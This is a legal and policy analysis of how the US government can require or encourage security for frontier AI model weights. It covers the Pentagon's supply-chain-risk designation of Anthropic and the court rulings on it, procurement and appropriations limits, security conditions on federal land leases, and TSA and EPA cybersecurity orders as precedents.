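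In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

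He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and stop it working with the military or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The Pentagon chose exclusion, so it remains untested whether a priority order under that act can remove a supplier's terms of use.

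Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, in a social media post, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in his own post, adding that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have stopped a manufacturer of army boots from using Claude for its accounts.

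The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. Hegseth used two statutes, which sent the dispute to two courts. Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

### Two courts, two answers

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The wrong official wrote the four-page risk assessment, and the Pentagon did not explain, in the record or in the notices to Congress, what milder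 measures it had considered.

Lin also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. The government's own conduct hurt its case. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat, and the day after the designation his negotiator wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

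The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. An agency can therefore choose its suppliers, and sometimes its suppliers' suppliers, but cannot use that choice to cut a company off from the private market. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. Lin thought the company had barely argued the point, so the ruling is little guide to how a better argument would fare. She also made clear that the Pentagon could still pick another vendor and lawfully end Anthropic's contracts.

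The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the section 4713 designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a military conflict, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government.

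National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the result differed. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the hostile acts listed beside it, and that the majority's reading would let the government label any supplier a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

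Henderson's worry is well founded. As National Law Review points out, a software company that can cut off nonpaying customers could count as a risk under the majority's reading, because it could deny service to the government.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin saw the government's actions as punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit attributed them to a failed negotiation and noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. They differed partly because Lin reviewed the president's post and Hegseth's post banning all business with Anthropic, as well as a formal designation, and the two posts contain the angriest language in the record.

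The section 3252 designation is void under a permanent injunction, while the section 4713 designation remains in force. Defence contractors may not use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

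### Could the Pentagon exclude a developer for weak security?

Both statutes seem to fit poor security better than they fit Anthropic's restrictions. If a developer's defences were so weak that a foreign intelligence service could break into its training systems and plant a backdoor in a model the Pentagon was about to install, there would be a risk of sabotage by an adversary. That risk would satisfy Lin's reading of section 3252 and even Henderson's narrower reading of section 4713, because the intruder's motive would be plainly hostile. The Pentagon would still have to follow the statutes' procedures, show solid evidence and explain why nothing milder would work.

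Theft is harder to bring within either law, because a spy who copies a model's weights does not change how the Pentagon's version works. Section 4713 mentions extracting data, and the government could argue that weights are data, but the definition concerns interference with products that the government uses. The theft of a commercial model that no agency has bought would fit that definition even less.

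Exclusion is also an odd remedy for weak security, because it keeps a doubtful model out of government systems without making the developer's weights any harder to steal.

### The termination clause in NSPM-11

During the litigation, NSPM-11 made the Pentagon's position policy for all the national security agencies. Section 2 requires contract terms ensuring that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the agencies rely on. According to Crowell & Moring, section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts, for default or for convenience, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the section 2 policies.

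The government can end almost any contract for convenience, meaning that it no longer wants the work, and it then pays for what the supplier has done. Termination for default means that the supplier broke the agreement. It can make the supplier pay the extra cost of a replacement, and it damages the supplier's chances of winning later contracts. A company does not default by enforcing restrictions written into its contract. Section 3(b) applies only as far as the law permits, so agencies would probably have to end such a contract for convenience, which they could already do. Under the memorandum, however, an official who might have negotiated now has a presidential instruction to terminate.

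Section 2 has some bearing on weight security because it uses the word "adversary". A developer that kept letting intruders into its training systems would leave an adversary able to modify the model, and an agency could treat this as a reason to end the contract. But "pattern of conduct" reads more naturally as describing deliberate choices than security lapses, and the memorandum sets no standard for guarding commercial weights. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks what the United States gains if it loses access to the talent and technology of one of the world's leading AI companies. The same question would arise if an agency ended its contract with a developer that had excellent models but mediocre security.

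### What the vaccine cases show about a broader clause

Section 1513 depends on the Pentagon writing a framework and then putting it into contracts. A president who wanted to move faster could order every agency to add a clause on securing model weights immediately. President Biden tried this method in September 2021 with Executive Order 14042, which directed agencies to require contractors to follow guidance from a federal Covid-19 task force. The guidance required contractors' employees to be vaccinated, including many who did no federal work but shared a workplace with people who did.

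Biden relied on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Its stated purpose is to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying things, and it lets the president issue directives he considers necessary to carry it out. Biden's lawyers reasoned that requiring vaccination would reduce absences, so contractors would finish on time and at lower cost. They had a precedent from 1979, when the D.C. Circuit let President Carter hold contractors to wage and price guidelines because lower prices would save the government money.

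States that held federal contracts sued, as did a builders' trade association, and the federal appeals courts divided:

- The Eleventh Circuit, in August 2022, held that the act's statement of purpose gives the president no power by itself. He needs a specific provision to carry out, and the judges found none for vaccination.
- The Fifth Circuit, in December 2022, treated the mandate as a major question that needed clear authorisation from Congress. On the government's logic, the majority warned, a president could order contractors' employees to lose weight.
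- The Sixth Circuit, in January 2023, held that the act is about the efficiency of the government's own purchasing, which does not extend to the health of its suppliers' staff.
- The Ninth Circuit, in April 2023, upheld the mandate. It thought that the major questions doctrine did not apply to a president acting as a customer, and that the link to efficiency was close enough.

Biden revoked the order in May 2023, before the Supreme Court ruled on it, and the Ninth Circuit then withdrew its decision because the dispute was over. The three rulings against the mandate still stand, though all of them reviewed preliminary injunctions, where judges decide only who is likely to win. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore most frontier developers, moved closer to those three courts by rejecting a presidential minimum wage for contractors under the same act, although two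 other appeals courts accepted it.

Suppose a president used the Procurement Act to require any company selling AI to a federal agency to protect all its frontier weights to SL4. That requirement combines several demands, some with a stronger legal basis than others. Protecting the copy the agency uses is an ordinary contract term. Protecting the training of a model the agency is going to buy is also closely linked to procurement, because tampering with the training would compromise the product. Here the president would be on much firmer legal ground than Biden was with his vaccine mandate for contractors, because buyers routinely care whether a product is sound and rarely ask about the medical history of the people who made it.

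The clause would probably fail where it requires the company to protect every other model it owns. The theft of a model that no agency uses does not make the government's purchases slower or more expensive. Preventing it would benefit the country as a whole, and the Procurement Act was not written to provide that benefit. A court that follows the Sixth or Eleventh Circuit would probably treat this requirement like Biden's vaccine mandate, as a duty that has little to do with what the government is buying. But a judge might be less willing to call the clause a major question, because it would affect perhaps a dozen firms, while Biden's mandate covered millions of workers.

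The Trump administration still uses contracts to enforce its employment policies, and this practice has avoided further scrutiny by judges "for the moment" (Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen, 2026, *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge*). On 20 November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump also ordered all federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and to withhold whatever officials decide is privileged. If that order survives, congressional committees may find it harder to learn from contractors how the government handles AI security.

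### Refusing the contract, and what the contract leaves out

A developer that dislikes a security clause can refuse to sign. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude if the Pentagon wanted a different supplier. Anthropic could bear the direct loss, since the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since its exclusion.

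Losing the customers who sell to the military would cost Anthropic far more. Anthropic estimated, and the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's ruling removed the broadest of those measures, but a National Law Review article predicts that some contractors will drop Claude entirely because they can't tell where contract work ends and office administration begins. Refusing the government's terms would be harder for companies that earn less from the private market than Anthropic does. A refusal also reduces the government's say over security, because a company that gives up defence work is eventually no longer bound by the security rules that come with it.

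A developer that does sign a contract takes on duties only for the system it covers, and usually after it has finished training the model. Anthropic had already trained Mythos when it briefed officials about it and later gave government partners access. Even a strict clause in a contract to use Mythos could not have governed how the company guarded the weights during training.

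## Federal money and federal land as conditions for security

A president who wants a say in how developers guard their weights during training has to offer them something before training starts, such as money for security work, help from government experts, or land for the data centre where they will train. In return, the developer would accept security conditions. What a president can offer depends on what Congress has funded and which land it lets departments lease.

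### How far an order can stretch a budget

The Constitution's Appropriations Clause lets money leave the Treasury only when Congress has provided for it by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) explains that this clause limits every power the president has, including those directly from the Constitution. Even if a court accepted that the president, as commander in chief, could post guards at a private data centre, he could not pay them unless Congress had provided money for that purpose.

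An appropriation usually sets an amount, a period and a purpose. Suppose Congress gives an agency $50 million for one fiscal year to defend federal civilian networks. The agency cannot spend $60 million, keep what is left for next year's needs, or use any of it to secure a private developer's server rooms. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) explains that Congress also restricts how agencies move money between appropriations, and that agencies must generally hand any money they receive to the Treasury. An agency that charged developers for security tests could not spend the fees unless a statute allowed it to.

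The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to commit more money than Congress has provided, or to commit money before Congress has provided it. Knowingly overspending is a federal crime, according to a Department of Justice legal opinion, and the agency's head must report violations to the president and Congress. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Antideficiency Act Background*, the Act also bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, so an agency short of experts cannot simply borrow a developer's engineers for free. The Congressional Research Service notes that when appropriations lapsed at the start of the 2026 fiscal year, agencies generally had to stop work until Congress acted.

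Within those limits, a president has considerable discretion. Congress often provides one sum for several activities and leaves the agency to divide it. The Supreme Court has held that judges cannot review that division under the Administrative Procedure Act if the statute does not restrict it. A president could therefore tell the NSA to move analysts from another task to helping AI developers, as long as the same appropriation covers both. Congress can block such a move by forbidding it in a spending act.

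### The clearinghouse and the agencies behind it

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that asks for early access to new models, also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the national cyber director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The clearinghouse is meant to gather information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 9 July, the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. The briefing found it unclear how agencies would pay for the clearinghouse or for the cybersecurity tools that the order promises to states and local authorities.

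The request may be missing because presidents normally send Congress their budgets early in the year, and Trump signed the order in June. The clearinghouse still had to start with staff and money that Congress had provided for other work. A stopgap spending act might not help, because such acts usually continue the previous year's funding without paying for new activities.

A shortage of money could also weaken the government's own security. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems may attract attackers. A developer that shares an unreleased model under the order's voluntary review has to trust that the agencies can afford to protect it.

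Some of those agencies have been cut more than others. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from a liberal law and policy institute, reported in June that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office, and the White House's latest budget proposal would cut its funding by a further $700 million. The NSA had largely escaped steep cuts but had lost senior leaders in a purge the year before. The institute is a critic of the administration, and its description of CISA as "in tatters" is a judgement, but the staffing and budget figures can be checked.

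CISA's losses matter less to developers than one might expect, because NSPM-11 assigns other agencies, including the NSA through its AI Security Center, to help willing companies. CISA mainly helps organisations such as hospitals and utilities, which a thief might attack with a stolen model. Congress funds the NSA through a classified budget, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the AI Security Center could send to visit developers.

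The other likely source of help is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The government can use that access to learn what a model can do. Judging whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model takes different staff, such as people who have broken into networks for a living and people who know how spies recruit insiders.

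### What a secure facility costs

IFP estimates that full SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The $700 million that the White House wants to cut from CISA would cover a few per cent of that, even if Congress gave it all to one developer.

The IFP estimate covers whole facilities, though, so it probably includes buildings and equipment a developer would have bought anyway. For comparison, the investment firm Brookfield Asset Management expects to spend $100 billion on a planned data centre on federal land in Kentucky, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). About 30 per cent will go on building the data centre and its power supply, and the rest on chips, servers and other equipment. The price of the most secure kind of facility is thus in the same range as that of an ordinary very large one. The difference between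 the two would be more useful to a president, but the IFP estimate doesn't give it.

Federal money matters most for security that does not exist yet. RAND's 2024 assessment found that SL5 was out of reach, and if it still is, an order to reach it would achieve nothing, however sound its legal basis. Research funding might eventually make SL5 achievable. The June order directs officials to look for federal grants for research, but that research is on using AI to find software vulnerabilities, which is a different problem.

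The cheaper kinds of government help, such as threat briefings and checks on job applicants, mostly take officials' time, and agencies can offer them out of existing budgets if the president makes them a priority. Agencies cannot pay for buildings that way, so it is more practical for them to get involved when a developer is about to build one with its own money.

### The sites offered in January 2025

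Six days before he left office, President Biden tried to attach security conditions to the use of federal land. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the secretaries of defence and energy each to find at least three sites, if possible, that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres. The companies would own what they built. The target was for the data centres to be fully operating by the end of 2027.

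A company that wanted a site would have had to accept several duties related to security:

- Its bid had to include a plan for security measures, including rules on which people and materials could enter, and officials had to consider those measures in choosing winners.
- It had to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered property developed, used or stored at the site, "including AI model weights".
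- It had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on research and testing, to assess the risks of models developed or run there.
- It had to report who was investing in the site and in the models running on it, and limit the role of anyone to whom the secretaries objected on national security grounds.

The Defense Department also had a year to write regulations, with penalties, for protecting the computing hardware at its sites, and the Energy Department had to impose the same requirements as far as the law allowed.

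The standards would have applied to weights from the start of training, which a contract for a finished model does not cover. The order's wording covers weights "developed" on the site, so the government could have argued that a copy sent to another data centre still needed the same protection, though the developer would have replied that a lease governs only the land.

The order left NIST and the AI Safety Institute to choose the security requirements from available standards, in consultation with the secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence, so it did not settle how strict those requirements would be. The lessee also had to pay fair market value for the land, pay for environmental reviews, buy enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour, and plan to offer spare computing capacity to small firms.

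### Why a landlord can ask for more

The order told two departments how to lease their land, and nobody had to bid, so it did not need a statute that regulates AI developers. The departments did need statutes that let them lease land, which Congress had passed long before. The main one for the Defense Department lets the secretary lease property on terms he considers good for national defence or the public interest. The Energy Department has similar powers. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, traces them to the Atomic Energy Act and the act that created the department.

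Biden's lawyers wrote the lease conditions to fit the secretaries' legal powers. The order required the terms only as far as they were consistent with those powers and with "national defense, national security, or the public interest". It also told each secretary to determine, site by site, whether the law allowed the land to be leased for this purpose. A term that protects model weights from foreign spies is easy to defend as serving national security, so in a legal challenge the president would have been acting with the approval of Congress, Jackson's strongest category of presidential power.

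Leasing law adds another reason to ask for security. According to Perkins Coie's *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025), Defense Department leases typically run for less than five years unless the secretary decides that a longer term is in the public interest. A developer is unlikely to spend tens of billions of dollars on a building with so short a lease, so it needs that decision. Before making it, the secretary can reasonably ask how the developer will guard what it keeps there.

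Conditions on grants are harder to add. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts treat conditional federal funding somewhat like a contract, so the recipient must know the terms and accept them freely. Some appeals courts also hold that the terms must be clear from the statute itself, which means an agency cannot supply them later. Most of these cases concern money for states, but an agency that added a condition on securing model weights to an existing grant programme for companies would invite the same objection. Congress would probably have to write the condition for a subsidy, whereas it has already let the secretaries choose the terms of a lease.

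Even as a landlord, the government has limited power to set conditions. If the Energy Department had leased a company one site and demanded SL4 at all its other data centres, the company could have argued that the demand had nothing to do with the land, much as contractors argued about the vaccine mandate. The 2025 order made no such demand, and no court ruled on the terms it included.

### What the July 2025 order kept

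President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after just over six months. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), keeps the offer of federal land, names the leasing statutes and adds a plan for financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. It drops the security plans, the standards, the agreement with the AI Safety Institute and the limits on investors, and it doesn't mention model weights. Leases on military bases remain "subject to security and force protection considerations", which most naturally means the safety of the base.

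The Energy Department had already changed course by April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), issued that month, listed 16 possible sites and asked companies what they would want. It cited Trump's policy on AI leadership and mentioned physical security and cybersecurity only as possible "challenges" that companies could comment on. A month later CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, urged the department to prioritise security in choosing sites.

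Trump's order does not stop the secretaries from adding security terms to leases, since they keep their powers under the leasing statutes, and the Energy Department has added some. The general lease requirements in its October 2025 solicitation for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, include a ban on "entities of concern", rules on disclosing foreign connections and a due diligence review (Department of Energy 2025). MeriTalk reported that bidders also had to provide for cybersecurity compliance. The rules on foreign connections resemble Biden's limits on investors. They help keep a hostile government from leasing the land, but they offer little protection against one hacking the company that leases it.

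### Tenants who do not train models

The companies that the Energy Department has chosen so far include Brookfield, an investment firm, and Amentum, an engineering contractor. Brookfield will develop and operate the Kentucky site, a former uranium plant at Paducah, and in July 2026 it was still discussing who would use the space. The same month, the department picked Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that this was not a final award and that safety and security reviews were still to come, which leaves officials time to add terms.

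A security condition in those leases would bind Brookfield or Amentum. It would bind the AI developer that rents the machines only if the developer's own agreement with the landlord repeated it. Biden's order accounted for this by placing duties on companies "owning or operating" the data centres and by requiring standards for all work on the site. A secretary who wanted to protect model weights at Paducah would similarly have to require the lessee to pass the security terms on to its customers.

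The duties would also need to cover the people who build and staff the site. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at Paducah. Most of these workers would have no access to any model, but RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes physical break-ins and bribery, so even an electrician can be useful to a spy. As landlord, the government can make background checks a condition of entry. Export rules and reporting duties don't give it that much control over a building.

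### Developers that can build elsewhere

The value of the offer depends on how badly a developer needs it. CNAS describes energy as a critical bottleneck for new data centres and thinks federal sites could ease it. If a site came with power and quick permits, a company might well accept strict security in exchange. At Oak Ridge, however, the projects would be "solely funded by the applicants", according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. Federal sites aren't necessarily quick to develop either, because federal and state permitting rules still apply there, as Perkins Coie points out. Paducah should be complete in 2031, so security conditions there could do little to protect the models that developers are training now.

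Trump's July 2025 order also weakened the government's bargaining position by promising faster environmental and permitting reviews to large data centre projects generally, including those on private land. A developer that builds on its own property can get much of the benefit without leasing federal land or meeting any security condition. The administration attached no security requirement to the faster reviews, though it could have limited them to companies that met a security standard, at least where the permitting statutes left it that discretion.

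The richest developers have the least reason to accept conditions on federal money or land. Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and a company that rich can rent or build data centres with private money. It could also lease a federal site, meet every security term there and still keep a second copy of its best weights in a less protected building elsewhere. Loans and cheap land would appeal most to smaller developers, whose weights are usually less worth stealing.

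## Two earlier tests: security orders for pipelines and for water systems

A developer that can do without federal money and land has to change its security only if a law requires it. Two agencies have recently tried to impose cybersecurity requirements on essential services without a new act of Congress. In 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered pipeline companies to protect their computer systems, and those orders were still binding in January 2026. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems, but a court blocked the instruction four months later.

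Before the pipeline and water orders, the government relied mostly on voluntary measures. In 2012 the Cybersecurity Act, a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, twice fell short of the sixty votes it needed in the Senate. In February 2013 President Obama responded with Executive Order 13636, which told NIST, the federal standards institute, to write cybersecurity standards and practices that companies could choose to adopt. NIST published the first version of this Cybersecurity Framework a year later. The order gave agencies no new power over companies, but it told those that already regulated critical infrastructure to check whether their existing statutes would let them require something like the framework. A president could order a similar framework for model weights now, but developers would also be free to ignore it.

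### The pipeline directives

Pipeline security also depended on voluntary guidelines until 2021. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) did not track which companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For a week, the attack shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline serving the East Coast.

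TSA issued its first directive that month. According to JD Supra, it required operators to report cybersecurity incidents within 12 hours to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency; name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time; and assess their own weaknesses within 30 days. A second, much more demanding directive took effect on 26 July. Operators had to adopt specified defences, write a contingency and recovery plan, and review the design of their systems. TSA drew the defences from NIST guidelines and recent CISA alerts, according to the Federal Register notice.

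These orders carried civil penalties. TSA's statute sets a maximum of $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. The maximum fine for ignoring a Defense Production Act questionnaire is also $10,000, but it does not increase for each day of noncompliance.

TSA's power to issue the directives comes from the law that created the agency after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the agency's head decides that protecting transport cannot wait, the law requires him to issue a regulation or directive at once, without public notice or comment. The order expires after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from other departments, including Defense, Justice and the Treasury, ratifies it. The board approved the first directive on 3 July, according to *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), a notice from the Department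 of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. It approved the second in August by what DHS (2021) called unanimous consensus. A ratified directive can last up to a year, so TSA has to reissue it to keep it in force.

Operators found the second directive hard to comply with. TSA sent it to them directly and withheld it from the public, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Issues Second Security Directive for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2021). The security firm Dragos, which sells services to such companies, describes their complaints in *How to Implement the Revised TSA Pipeline Security Directive*. Operators could get copies but were limited in sharing them with the contractors and vendors who would do much of the work. They also thought the requirements were too prescriptive, and much of the equipment built into pipelines could not easily meet them.

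TSA rewrote the directive in July 2022 with what it called extensive input from industry (TSA, 2022). The new version set the results that operators had to achieve and let them choose how. Each operator now writes a plan for TSA to approve. According to Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), the version that took effect in May 2025 requires the plan to cover identifying critical systems, dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach another, controlling access and monitoring continuously. An official estimate in PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) puts the paperwork at 80,231 hours a year for about 100 operators. That is roughly 800 hours each, or less than half of one full-time job, and excludes the cost of the defences themselves.

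### An emergency that lasts for years

The main court challenge to this method came from the rail company CN. TSA had issued similar directives to railroads since October 2022, and CN sued over the 2024 and 2025 versions. It mainly argued that a years-long threat is not an emergency. Two rail industry associations supported CN in a brief that objected to "continuous renewal" of the first directive, according to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*.

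The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for TSA in August 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, which FindLaw reproduces. The judges admitted that CN's view had "intuitive appeal" but relied on the statute, which requires only that the head of TSA determine that immediate action is needed. They pointed out that the United States has been in a declared emergency over Iran since 1979. TSA had also updated its intelligence for each renewal, and the board had repeatedly agreed with the agency. CN complained that TSA had never weighed the costs, which the agency itself put at about $100 million a year for freight railroads under its proposed permanent rule. The court answered that the statute requires TSA to weigh costs for a "regulation" and does not mention directives.

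CN also argued that TSA had no power over rail cybersecurity. The statute does not grant that power explicitly, but the court found it in a "mosaic" of provisions that make TSA responsible for security in all modes of transportation, require it to plan for threats and let it issue the regulations it needs. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit reached the same result for airports in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration*. Judge Rao (2026) relied on TSA's broad security mandate and on a provision that names "cyber attack" as a threat to aviation that TSA must review. The court did not decide the airport's argument that the oversight board should have ratified the order, because the airport had never raised it with TSA.

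Neither TSA nor the Chicago judges thought directives should be the permanent solution. The court said they are "probably not the appropriate mechanism" for setting up elaborate, permanent compliance programmes, and it was somewhat reassured that TSA was working on an ordinary rule. TSA had proposed that rule, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management*, in November 2024. It would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, at an estimated cost of $2.14 billion over ten years. Pipeline and rail operators would measure themselves every year against a target based on the NIST framework, a voluntary document first published in 2014. TSA would be using its statutory authority to adopt much of that framework as a binding rule.

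The rule has not advanced since comments closed in February 2025, and it was still unfinished in June 2026. The three TSA actions that DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026) planned for the fiscal year concerned identity cards, drones and the vetting of transport workers. The White House's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, included no TSA rule as of 21 October 2026. The court's expectation that a permanent rule was near now looks optimistic. If TSA keeps renewing the directives without finishing the rule, a later court may be less willing to accept the delay.

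### The water memorandum

The EPA instead relied on existing regulations. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, states inspect public water systems about every three years through sanitary surveys. On 3 March 2023 the agency sent states a memorandum that interpreted the regulations as requiring these surveys to also evaluate the security of operational technology, meaning the computers that run pumps, valves and treatment equipment. States that did this through an equivalent programme were exempt from including it in the surveys. Utilities would have had to repair the weaknesses that inspectors found, according to JD Supra.

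An agency may explain what its existing rules mean without asking for public comment, but it may not use such an explanation to create a new duty. The memorandum was clearly open to challenge on this point, because states had been running these surveys for years without being told that the regulations required them to examine computer security.

On 17 April, Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa asked the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers them, to review the memorandum, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. The American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association joined the case on the states' side (Bond Case Briefs, *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations*, 2023). Water industry groups had already told the EPA that the surveys would be an ineffective way to improve cybersecurity and would burden both utilities and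 states, according to the summary of their letter in NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023). The objection is partly practical, because an inspector who knows pipes and chlorine does not necessarily know how to judge a network's security.

On 12 July the court suspended the memorandum while the case went on, and on 11 October the EPA withdrew it. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023), Radhika Fox, who ran the agency's Office of Water, attributed the decision to the litigation and encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily. The agency still considered cybersecurity essential.

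The Eighth Circuit therefore never decided whether the Safe Drinking Water Act could support the requirement. The stay suggests the judges thought the states had a serious case, but the EPA might still have won. The agency might also have tried again with a proposed rule, which would have resolved the complaint about process but not the one about authority.

### Why one survived

| | Pipelines | Water systems |
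|---|---|---|
| Statute | Makes TSA responsible for transport security and provides for security directives | Protects the safety of drinking water; the EPA inferred a cybersecurity duty from its rules on inspections |
| Existing regulator | TSA, which can give orders to operators directly | State agencies, which inspect utilities under EPA supervision |
| Process | Emergency directive without public comment, then ratification by a board | Memorandum interpreting old rules, without public comment |
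| Outcome | Renewed since 2021; courts upheld similar orders for railroads and airports | Stayed after four months, withdrawn after seven |

Both sectors had a regulator before the agencies acted, so the lack of one cannot explain the EPA's defeat. But the agencies dealt with different parties, which affected who fought back. TSA could write to about 100 companies, while the EPA needed state governments to do the work, and some of them had their own lawyers and political reasons to refuse.

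The statutes differ less than the outcomes suggest. Neither contains an explicit instruction to regulate the computers of pipelines or waterworks, but TSA's whole job under its statute is security, which ordinarily includes protecting control systems from hackers. The EPA's statute is about clean water, so the agency had to rely on a rule about inspections to regulate computer networks.

Both agencies also skipped public comment, but only TSA had permission from Congress to do so. In a separate case, TSA wanted airports to screen their own workers for weapons, and it consulted airport operators but not the public. The D.C. Circuit ruled against TSA for skipping public comment, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* (2025). TSA had the same security mission as in the cybersecurity cases, and it apparently lost this time because it had not used an emergency procedure. An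 emergency would have been hard to claim anyway, because TSA took nearly three years to finish the rule, as Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025) wrote for the court.

### What a frontier developer has and lacks

No statute makes an agency responsible for the security of AI companies the way TSA is responsible for that of pipelines. The closest equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which covers sixteen sectors, including information technology. Under CISA's proposed rule, companies above the government's small-business threshold would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The large developers would probably fall within the rule, and copying a model's weights would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. CISA could follow up with questions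 and then a subpoena, and could refer a company that ignored the subpoena to the Attorney General.

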